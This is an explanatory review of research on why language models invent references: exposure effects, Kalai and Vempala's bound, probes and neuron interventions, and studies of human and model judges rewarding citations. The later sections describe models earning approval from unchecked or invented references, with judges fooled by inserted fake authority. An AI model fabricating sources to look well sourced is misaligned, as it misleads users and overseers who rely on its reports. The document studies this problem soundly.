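| Volume and issue | 12(1) | None identified, but roughly right for 2010, since Webber's article is in 14(4) |
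| Pages | 1–10 | None identified, but plausible for the first article in a volume |

The 2005 and 2007 papers both appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, but the model gave a different journal, one whose name suits an article on customer data, so it did not simply join the two records.

The sources in the right-hand column are inferred from resemblance. Nobody has traced the output to particular training documents, and because the initials are wrong, the surnames may have come from other people.

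Niimi compares blending to what can happen in a Hopfield network, a type of artificial memory that settles on the stored pattern closest to its input. If two stored patterns are very similar, the network can settle on a mixture that matches neither. Niimi offers this as an analogy and did not examine GPT-4.1's internal workings.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, describe a related mechanism. A model is trained on more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the stored facts overlap, and recalling one also brings up traces of others. Frequent exposure to a fact strengthens it, and a larger model reduces the overlap. On this account, more exposure would help with weakly remembered papers like those behind the marketing reference, but it might do little for two famous papers with nearly identical titles and authors.

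### The bound on facts seen once

Niimi's results show that recall improves with exposure. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proves that if a model is calibrated, the share of its generated claims that are false must be close to, or above, the share of training facts that appear only once.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to whole claims, such as a complete reference. For any probability *z*, the claims that a calibrated model generates with probability *z* have an average probability of *z* in real text.

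The simplest version of the theorem considers a model that generates text without a prompt, and makes four assumptions:

1. Each training document contains at most one claim, and the documents are independent random draws from a source that does not change.
2. Every claim in the training data is true.
3. Possible false claims vastly outnumber true ones.
4. The training data give no hint about which unseen claims are true. All of them are equally likely to be true, and the model has no reason to expect one to be more common than another.

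The proof starts with the Good-Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, for estimating how much a sample has missed. In a sample of ten documents that each cite one paper, four might cite paper A, three might cite paper B, and one each might cite papers C, D and E. A document picked at random from the ten then has a 3 in 10 chance of citing a paper that none of the other nine cite. The share of documents whose fact appears only once in the sample, here 30%, therefore estimates the chance that the next document will contain a new fact.

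A calibrated model must give unseen claims about the same total probability as they have in real text. Under the third assumption, almost all of these claims are false, and under the fourth, the model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false claims.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the result is

H ≥ M − C − 3e<sup>−s</sup>/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n)

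Here *H* is the share of generated claims that are false, *n* is the number of training documents, and *M* is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by *n*. *C* is the calibration error, which runs from 0 to 1. The quantity e<sup>−s</sup> is an upper limit on the ratio of true claims to false ones, and *δ* is the accepted risk that the bound fails.

With ten documents, the last term is larger than 1, so the bound allows any error rate, including zero. The following hypothetical example uses a million documents and *δ* = 0.01.

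| Term | Invented figures | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen once, *M* | 200,000 of 1,000,000 documents | 0.2000 |
| Calibration error, *C* | 3% | −0.0300 |
| Allowance for true guesses | One true claim for every million false ones | −0.0003 |
| Allowance for sampling | 1,000,000 documents | −0.0062 |
| Lowest possible false share, *H* | | 0.1635 |

With 99% probability, at least 16% of the claims this model generates will be false, even though every document in its training data was true. Better data cleaning or a different network design would not remove this minimum. Kalai and Vempala also show that a much higher minimum could not hold in general. Their example is a nearly calibrated model for which at most a fraction *M* of the generated claims are false. It divides a total probability of *M* evenly among the claims it has not seen, and the rest evenly among those it has.

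Experiments show the predicted relationship. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple language models on samples of 10,000 film records and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. A false-output rate below *M* is consistent with the bound because the models' calibration error also rose.

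These models also show blending in its simplest form. They predict each entry in a record from only the one before it, so if a director made two films, a model can go from the title of one to the director's name, and then to the genre and year of the other. Miao and Kearns found the same general trend when they further trained four small modern language models on made-up biographies.

### Whether the bound covers references

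Kalai and Vempala doubt that their theorem explains invented references, though others often cite it as the explanation. Authors and publishers want people to find their papers, so even an uncited paper tends to appear on a CV, a university page and several indexes. If few references occur only once, *M* is small and the bound requires little or no invention. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may instead invent references because their capacity is limited and they have to store much else.

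*Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a rough check. Of the 1.92 million papers it collected, 37% had no more than two citations. *M* could still be low, because it is a share of documents, and a paper with 5,000 citations counts 5,000 times. The collection has at least 41 million citations, counting each paper at the bottom of its citation range. If each citation put one copy of the reference into the training data, *M* would be below 2%, even if every paper with two citations or fewer counted as seen once.

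The result depends heavily on how much of the literature the training data include. If the data held a random tenth of those citations, *M* would be about 5% by the same kind of estimate. If they held a hundredth, it would be nearly 40%, because many moderately cited papers would then appear only once. Developers rarely disclose what they train on. Zhong and colleagues searched two open training collections for 6,048 papers and found that those with four citations or fewer hardly appeared. Their search missed titles with slightly different punctuation or capitals, so true coverage is probably higher. Kalai and Vempala's doubt is reasonable, but they did not measure *M* for references, and nobody seems to have done so for a commercial model.

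The fourth assumption is also too strong for references. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object that some unseen scientific claims are more plausible than others. They add a middle group of candidates that the data make plausible but don't establish as true or false, from which a model can produce new truths as well as errors. Part of a reference works like this, since a model that knows the journal and year can often infer the volume. But a model can't infer a title this way, because thousands of titles would suit a marketing paper on customer data, very few of them belong to real papers, and no rule distinguishes those from the rest.

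The theorem also allows a model to avoid errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues extend the argument to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know", and point out that a model would make no errors if it always gave that answer. It would predict real text poorly, though, and its large calibration error would reduce the lower bound in the original formula to zero. The bound therefore describes errors that result from predicting text well, and developers can avoid it in post-training by giving up some calibration. Post-training can also encourage guessing if developers use tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

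GPT-4.1 had been through post-training, so the theorem has little direct bearing on Niimi's 17%. Niimi's prompt also made it hard for the model to decline, because it could leave fields blank but had to return five papers on every topic.

### What exposure leaves unexplained

Citation count is only a proxy for how often a reference appeared in a model's training data. Niimi took the counts in October 2025, but GPT-4.1's training data end in June 2024, so the counts include more than a year of citations that the model could not have seen. Citation count also depends on a paper's age as well as its fame. A new paper has had little time to collect citations or to enter a training set. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of generated references that were invented rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025.

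Zhong and colleagues give the proxy better support. Papers with more citations had more Google results and generally appeared more often in the two open training collections. The researchers then gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers in eight disciplines and asked who wrote them. They calculated the error rate by dividing the number of wrong and missing names by the number of distinct names in the real list and the model's list combined. If a model names two of a paper's three authors and invents a third, the rate is 50%. The error rate was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones, and the trend held in every model and discipline. Niimi's main result, which came from a hundred references from one model, therefore holds much more broadly, although the exact thresholds may not.

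In a follow-up test, Zhong and colleagues turned the question into multiple choice and concluded that most failures on little-cited papers came from trouble retrieving the authors' names, rather than from never having learned them. Choosing the right author list takes much less knowledge than producing it, since a faint association may be enough, but the models evidently retained some trace of the papers.

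Model size matters too. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from broad subjects with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. For the 16 models in their main analysis, they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where *P* is the number of weights in the model, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and 74% to 94% within single families of models. This fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion about capacity, because a larger model recalled more on the same topics. The measure of exposure is coarse, however. A broad topic also gives the model more famous papers to choose from, so it can do well without knowing the typical paper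 any better.

A model's references can become easier to verify without any change to its training data or weights. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked GPT-5.5 without a search tool for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, once with brief reasoning and once with longer reasoning. With longer reasoning, the share of references they could match to a catalogue record rose from 78.3% to 84.8%, and the share with no close match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. Some of the unmatched papers may exist, so the no-match figures are not exact rates of invention. The model may have recalled details better, or it may have switched to papers it had memorized well.

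Longer reasoning can also introduce errors into a reference that the model probably learned in training. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for famous journal articles on 25 computer science topics where most of the important work appears at conferences. The prompt required the models to fill in every field. Across 1,000 references, the models invented between 6% and 12%, depending on the model and setting. With little or no reasoning, they mostly listed conference papers or preprints instead of journal articles. With more reasoning they did this much less often, but the share of real papers falsely presented as journal articles rose from 4.8% to 10.8% for GPT-5.2 and from 6.8% to 12.8% for Gemini.

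One of these was Autoformer, a highly cited forecasting paper from the NeurIPS conference. The generated reference has the right authors, title and year but lists the paper in an IEEE journal, with a volume, issue and page range. Citing the conference version would have broken the user's rule.

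## What happens inside a model when it invents a reference

A model may process an invented reference differently from a real one, even when the two look alike. Agrawal (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, looked for a difference by repeatedly asking models who wrote the papers they cited. If a model names different authors each time, the paper probably doesn't exist. Models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent author lists for invented references but correct ones for real papers. Agrawal argued that in this sense a model does "know" when it is making a reference up.

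The inconsistency appears only if somebody asks. Other researchers have looked in the model's internal values for a sign of falsehood that might be present while the model is still writing.

### How a familiar name stops a model from declining

A language model processes text in layers, each with thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives. Most neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. The copy replaces the neurons with 30 million features. A feature is an artificial neuron that is inactive on most text and often responds to one recognisable thing, such as the city of Dallas. They traced which features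 raised or lowered the activation of others, then changed some features in the original model to see whether its answer changed.

In one test, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". Pretraining encourages this because the name of a sport usually comes next in such a sentence. When the researchers asked for Batkin's sport as a chat question, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of him. Developers train chat models to decline to answer in such cases.

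The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever the model replies to a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this group. In the question about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated a group of "known answer" features, which inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". To test this account, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the same features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers like "Underspecified".

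The same pathway can produce a false reference. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher in deep learning, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That is a famous deep learning paper, but Karpathy was not one of its authors. Lindsey and colleagues' explanation has four steps:

1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features.
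2. Karpathy's name activates several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan, though more weakly.
3. These features inhibit the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, so the model does not decline.
4. The model now has to give a title, and it gives a prominent one from the field it associates with Karpathy.

The error starts at the second step, where features that respond to a familiar person have the same effect as knowledge of that person's papers. When the researchers strongly inhibited those features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. They also asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors. The model declined, but it invented an answer when they artificially activated the "known answer" features.

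These interventions show that the features influence whether the model answers, but they are weaker evidence that the account is complete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features far beyond their normal activations to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successful cases. The Karpathy answer is one example, so it doesn't show how many false references arise this way.

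Open models also have an internal signal of whether a name is familiar, but not all of them use it to decline questions. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of activations in Google's Gemma-4-12B that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Pushing the activations towards "unfamiliar" made the model decline every question about well-known people, and pushing them the other way made it answer every question about unknown or invented people. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found a nearly perfect signal of unfamiliarity in small models that almost never declined and instead wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes.

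*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a pattern of activations that separated fake names from real ones perfectly but made refusal words less likely. When the model was asked for the capital of "Norlandia", a much stronger tendency to repeat the name dominated its internal prediction. A model can therefore internally distinguish an unfamiliar name from a real one and still invent an answer.

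### Accuracy across 108,000 references

The circuit study explains why a model answers at all, while *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, an April 2026 paper by Chen, Quan and colleagues, looks at which parts of the answer go wrong. They asked nine open models, none of which could search for papers, for references on 50 computer science topics in eight citation styles. For each topic and style, they requested lists of five, ten and 15 references, making 12,000 references per model and 108,000 in all.

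The researchers checked each reference against OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and then gave doubtful cases to a different model with web search. Two experts reviewed 200 of the resulting labels and agreed with 93% of them. The table shows the percentage of correct entries when the models listed five references and when they listed 15. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication.

| Model | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | Whole reference |
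|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 9.3 → 7.1 | 39.1 → 29.1 | 32.8 → 27.4 | 25.4 → 23.0 | 22.7 → 20.0 | 4.3 → 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.0 → 13.1 | 45.8 → 40.2 | 43.0 → 40.6 | 39.8 → 38.6 | 54.9 → 53.5 | 10.5 → 8.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 19.2 → 10.3 | 57.1 → 32.5 | 51.9 → 34.0 | 38.9 → 26.6 | 27.7 → 17.7 | 5.0 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 15.5 → 9.1 | 55.2 → 34.4 | 47.3 → 33.8 | 33.0 → 25.9 | 33.3 → 20.2 | 6.8 → 3.1 |
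| Moonlight-16B-Instruct | 9.6 → 6.2 | 44.8 → 31.2 | 35.2 → 27.8 | 26.2 → 20.4 | 38.6 → 29.8 | 4.3 → 2.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct | 15.4 → 8.2 | 52.7 → 34.1 | 45.5 → 33.6 | 33.2 → 25.5 | 32.6 → 20.4 | 5.0 → 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 20.4 → 10.2 | 39.8 → 22.5 | 44.1 → 25.5 | 29.0 → 17.5 | 23.7 → 25.5 | 3.2 → 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-14B | 7.7 → 3.4 | 22.0 → 10.9 | 26.4 → 21.5 | 19.8 → 12.5 | 13.2 → 6.4 | 1.1 → 0.4 |
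| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8 → 13.3 | 45.5 → 35.8 | 47.5 → 36.5 | 38.6 → 29.2 | 23.8 → 18.8 | 4.0 → 3.0 |

Authors were the least accurate field for every model and list length. Among the other descriptive fields, venues were the least accurate, while titles and years were about equally accurate. DOI accuracy varied most between models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave a correct DOI more often than a correct title. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model having memorised unusually many identifiers. That explanation is hard to reconcile with its lower accuracy on titles, and the check may have accepted some real DOIs that belong to other papers.

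Longer lists were less accurate in 53 of the table's 54 comparisons. The first two references in a list were the most reliable, probably because models tend to start with the papers they have memorized best. For the Qwen3 base model, title accuracy fell from 57.1% in lists of five to 32.5% in lists of 15. If the first five titles in the longer lists were as accurate as those in the short ones, about 20% of the other ten titles were correct.

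Error rates in any field differed by less than four percentage points between citation styles, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The set-up made an effect unlikely, however, because the models returned every reference as five labelled fields, and the requested style changed little about what they had to write.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into one that follows requests, also made little difference. In lists of 15, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B differed by no more than 2.5 points on any field. In lists of five they differed by up to six points, but neither was consistently better. This suggests that instruction tuning adds little knowledge of references. It is weaker evidence about whether the tuning teaches a model to decline, because every prompt asked for a set number of references.

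The last three models in the table had further training on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Chen and colleagues conclude that this kind of training harms recall. The 14-billion-weight version was clearly worse than the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The 32-billion-weight version's accuracy fell most on DOIs compared with its ordinary counterpart, but was slightly higher on authors.

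### Why authors come last

Authors come last in Chen and colleagues' order, although Niimi found that first authors were among the earliest details GPT-4.1 recalled. The two orders are compatible if Chen and colleagues counted an author list as wrong whenever one name was wrong. They gave the whole author list a single score and did not say what counted as correct.

A rough calculation shows how much such scoring could lower author accuracy. In lists of 15, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had 40.2% of titles and 13.1% of author fields right. If the authors were right only where the title was, about a third of the correctly titled references had correct authors. Suppose each of those papers had five authors and the model named each one correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The whole list would be right with probability

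0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

which matches the observed third. The first author would then be correct in about 32% of all references, much closer to the 38.6% for venues. The true figure could be higher still, since first authors are probably easier to recall than the names after them.

Whole-list scoring can therefore explain most of the gap, but nobody has confirmed that it does. The two studies also measured different things. Niimi's order describes how accuracy rose with citations among partly wrong references, whereas Chen and colleagues averaged over all references, including those to papers that do not exist. Chen's team recorded where each author's name began and ended, so scoring first authors separately would easily settle the question.

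### Reading errors from the model's internal values

Chen and colleagues next looked for signs of these errors inside Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model with the most fully correct references. For each token, every layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of those numbers and turns it into a probability:

P(error) = σ(w · h + b)

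Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* and *b* are values the probe learns from labelled examples, and *σ*, as before, keeps the result between 0 and 1. If such a simple calculation can predict errors, the hidden state contains information about them that is easy to extract.

The researchers fed finished references back into the model with tags around each field. For each field, they trained a probe on the hidden states of that field's tokens, then tested it on topics it had not seen. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen wrong entry a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

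Probes reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields. A probe trained to detect false authors was therefore almost useless for detecting false years. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. When they repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, the probes again worked within each field but transferred better between fields, so the degree of separation depends on the model.

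Probes may also transfer poorly because titles consist of words and years of digits. A probe trained only on titles may fail on years even if the model also carries a general sign of error. Some of the signal may come from the text itself. The probe for years worked best at layer 2 of 64, before the model had done much processing, so it may have learned partly that certain years are often wrong. A classifier trained only on the text of each reference would show how much of the result such cues explain.

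The probes used hidden states from tokens the model had already written. They therefore show that these states differ for a false field once it is written, but not that the difference was present before the model chose the field's first word.

### Amplifying and suppressing neurons

To find out whether particular neurons help cause the errors, Chen and colleagues first measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output:

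contribution = |a| · ‖w‖ ÷ ‖y‖

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, *y* is the layer's output, and *w* is the list of weights through which the neuron affects that output. The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and weights of length 0.5 has a contribution of 0.05 when the layer's output has length 20.

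The model has 1,769,472 such neurons. For each field, the researchers trained a classifier to predict errors from the neurons' contributions, with a penalty that reduced most neurons' weights to zero. They repeated this on 20 random halves of the data and kept the neurons that the classifier selected in more than 60% of the runs. They then narrowed these to neurons whose larger contributions were associated with more errors. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels as a check, no neuron passed.

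They then multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by a fixed factor while the model wrote new references. A factor of 4 amplifies a neuron and a factor of 0 switches it off. As a control, they switched off equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons in five trials. Each row below shows accuracy on one field when the researchers changed that field's neurons.

| Field | Unchanged | Amplified (× 4) | Switched off (× 0) | Random neurons switched off |
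|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons made every field less accurate, and accuracy on titles fell almost to zero. Chen and colleagues consider this the clearest evidence that the neurons cause errors. But the test had no matching control, because they switched random neurons off without also trying to amplify them. Amplifying 224 other active neurons fourfold might also damage the model's recall.

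Suppression matters more for reducing false references, but its benefits are uncertain. Compared with the unchanged model, accuracy rose by about six points for titles and authors, hardly changed for DOIs, and fell for years and venues. Each condition had only 100 references, with five for each of ten topics in each of two styles. If the conditions were independent samples of that size, chance alone would produce a difference as large as those for titles and authors about a quarter of the time.

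Suppression looks better when compared with switching off random neurons, leading by 22.9 points on titles. But 16.4 of those points come from the harm done by switching off the random neurons, a surprisingly large effect for so few. Suppression beat this control on four fields and tied on venues, with a p-value of 0.062, the lowest the test could give with the tie left out.

The effects were also less specific than the neurons' labels suggest. Switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy to 23.7%, but switching off the year neurons raised it almost as much, to 23.2%. Amplifying the DOI neurons fourfold, which should have caused errors, also raised author accuracy to 23.7%, and it improved accuracy on titles, years and venues. Either the model uses many of the same mechanisms for different fields, or a sample of 100 references is too small to separate the effects from noise.

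*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported similar neurons for factual errors in general, and found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could reliably predict such errors. The same neurons also predicted errors in base models, so they seem to arise during pretraining. This fits the small difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3.

Errors may not originate in such neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, applied a version of Gao and colleagues' method to Gemma 3 4B. The selected neurons again predicted errors, but 19 of the 22 were closely correlated with neurons that the method had not selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets that overlapped only moderately. Switching off the selected neurons for one set of trivia questions lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%,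 whereas removing a source of errors should raise it. Chen and colleagues' repeated selection guards against some of this instability, but other neurons could still carry much the same signal.

An intervention that beats a random control doesn't necessarily improve a model's answers either. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes one that seemed to affect when a model declined to answer far more than changing random features did. But when the answers were checked, wrong answers about familiar subjects had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to none. Chen and colleagues avoided this mistake by checking the references themselves. Their neuron results still come from one open model and one academic field, so they are more a promising lead than an established way to reduce false references.

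### Whether the model knows that a reference is false

A signal that a probe can read does not prove knowledge, because the probe is a separate classifier and can succeed even if the model does not use the information the probe finds. The signal may also track something that tends to accompany errors, such as unfamiliarity.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers, including answers to prompts that asked for references. On Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87. A single probe covered all these types of detail, so a model can have a fairly general internal sign of error even if probes trained on one field of a reference transfer poorly to other fields.

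The researchers then ran text written by one model through a second model and applied the second model's probe. The probes, which also slightly adjusted the model they were applied to, worked almost as well on other models' text as on text from their own model, with AUC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The second model had not written the text, so its signal could not have come from a record of inventing something. The signal resembles a well-read person's sense that a name or title is unfamiliar.

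That sense is useful but unreliable. With its threshold set to flag 10% of the real details, the linear probe caught about 65% of the false ones. In an answer with 80 real details and 20 false ones, it would flag about 13 false details and 8 real ones. The labels were also imperfect, because the automated checker that supplied them missed about a fifth of the errors in a controlled test. Obeso and colleagues also note that many errors are incorrect links between real things, so there is no invented name to detect. The Karpathy answer contains this kind of error, since both the researcher and the paper exist.

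Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this type of error by asking two open models 12,293 factual questions. They divided the wrong answers by whether each depended on what the model associated with the subject. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the answer, and if this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two often appear together. An unassociated error would be a guess at the birthplace of somebody the model has no information about.

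For Llama-3-8B, probes distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93, but associated errors with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.69. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and reveal little about whether its answer is true. This evidence suggests that a model's hidden states often indicate when it has little to recall, but do not reliably indicate that a reference is false.

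The errors that are hardest to detect are also more common for famous subjects. For the least-viewed subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of Llama-3-8B's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so the associated share of wrong answers rose from about one in 95 to nearly three in ten. If references follow the same pattern, internal signals should work best for invented papers on obscure topics and worst for a famous paper credited to the wrong famous researcher.

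## Whether rewards for looking well sourced add to the problem

Models often write a reference even when their hidden states indicate that they have little to recall. Post-training could teach a model to stop in such cases, but it could also teach the model to cite more. In one common method, people or other models compare pairs of answers and choose the better one in each pair. Developers train a reward model, a program that scores answers, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

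If the judges like references but don't check them, an invented reference earns as much reward as a real one. Training on approval would then increase the number of authority signals in a model's output, including false ones. This hypothesis has three premises:

1. People prefer answers with more citations, even if the citations do not support the answers.
2. Model judges, which developers often use in place of people, do the same.
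3. Training passes the preference on to the model.

### What people reward

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on a website where users put a question to two anonymous models with web search and picked the better answer. They estimated how features of the answers affected the odds of winning:

ln(odds that A beats B) = s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub> + β · d

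Here *s* is each model's general strength, and *d* is the normalised difference between the answers in some feature. For the number of citations, *β* was 0.209. Each unit of *d* therefore multiplies the odds of winning by e<sup>0.209</sup>, or 1.23, which raises an even chance to 55%. Length had a stronger effect, with a *β* of 0.334.

In about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each cited page with the claim it was meant to support. Users rewarded supporting citations (*β* = 0.29) and irrelevant ones (*β* = 0.27) almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. The irrelevant citations included pages on related subjects and cases where the claim went slightly beyond its source, which users could easily mistake for support. The results are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

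Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment on how references affect trust, with 4,927 people representative of American adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw answers with references and others saw answers without them. Within the first group, the researchers randomly varied whether the references were valid or were broken or invented.

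Participants trusted an answer more and were more willing to share it when it included references, with no detectable difference between valid and invalid ones. The increase was significant for only three of the nine questions when analyzed separately, and it was larger among people without a college degree. This is the best evidence that false references increase approval, although participants rated answers individually rather than choosing between two.

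Researchers who judge answers in their own field are harder to impress with extra citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices by 102 researchers on SciArena, a site that compares answers to scientific questions. It separated the effect of the number of citations from that of their diversity, which is higher when an answer spreads its citations over more sources. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in number lowered it by 3.5 points. In a smaller set of 169 choices, the gain for diversity was 11.7 points and the loss for number was 6.5.

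With diversity held constant, a higher number of citations largely reflects repetition, so this result does not mean that researchers dislike long reference lists. An answer that cites eight papers once each has the same diversity as one that cites each of them three times, but the second has 24 citations instead of eight. *SciArena* (2025), the site's own analysis, did not separate out diversity and found a slightly positive coefficient of 0.039 for the number of citations. Citations that supported the text had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant ones counted against an answer.

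Evidence from scholarly tasks is mixed. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that evaluators of literature reviews consistently preferred answers with more citations, and attributes this to "a visual bias". But voters on SciArena could open the cited sources, and they seem to have rewarded citations that held up. Whether people reward answers for looking well sourced therefore depends on who is voting and how closely they look. The premise that they do is well supported for the general public but doubtful for experts.

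### What model judges reward

Experiments on model judges usually add false signs of authority to the worse of two answers. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. They had a language model add invented citations, names of institutions and scholarly jargon to the incorrect answer, in the style of "According to a 2025 study by Dr. Smith at MIT". They left the correct answer plain. In a second set of 500 pairs from the same collection of questions, the incorrect answer was worded confidently and the correct one hesitantly.

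| Judge | Correct choices, invented citations | Same, after a warning | Correct choices, confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

Chance is 50%, so Gemma did no better than guessing when invented citations were present. Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges did on the same pairs without the citations, but the last column is a rough substitute. All three judges did well on similar questions when the wrong answer was merely confident, which suggests that the signs of authority caused most of the errors. The test can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the jargon that came with them.

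The judges could often have avoided these errors. Warning Claude about false authority before the comparison corrected 62 of its 106 wrong choices, while asking it to review its choice afterwards corrected only 28. In these reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still found no bias in its original choice because the answer was relevant to the question.

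Hou and colleagues gave their pairs of scientific answers to four open models that could not look up the sources. All four favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers had, by 5.2 to 7.5 points on the SciArena data. The number of citations had no significant effect on the choices of two models. Llama slightly favoured fewer citations, and Skywork, the only model trained specifically as a judge, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer when its citation count rose by one standard deviation.

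The same team then damaged the reference list of one answer in each of the 169 pairs and measured how often the judges still chose that answer. Shuffling the words of each title or changing the years lowered that rate by between 5.9 and 20.1 points. Swapping the web links, so that each title pointed to another paper on the list, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the judges. Unlike a shuffled title, a swapped link looks normal until somebody opens it. Such a judge should also miss an invented reference with a natural title, although the experiment did not include any.

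Oddly, wrong years in the past were penalised more than impossible years in the future, possibly because models favour whatever looks recent. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and writing labelled as new over writing labelled as old. However, none of the four judges had shown a significant preference for newer citations on the SciArena data.

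False authority can also count against an answer. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adding authoritative statements to the worse answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of human preferences from 66% to 80%, possibly because the added claims made the model examine those answers more closely. Reasoning models were more easily misled on factual questions. *Belief in Authority* (2026) objects that artificially inserted cues are unrealistic. These experiments show that false authority can sway model judges, sometimes strongly, but they don't show that the judges generally prefer answers with more citations.

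### Whether training passes the preference on

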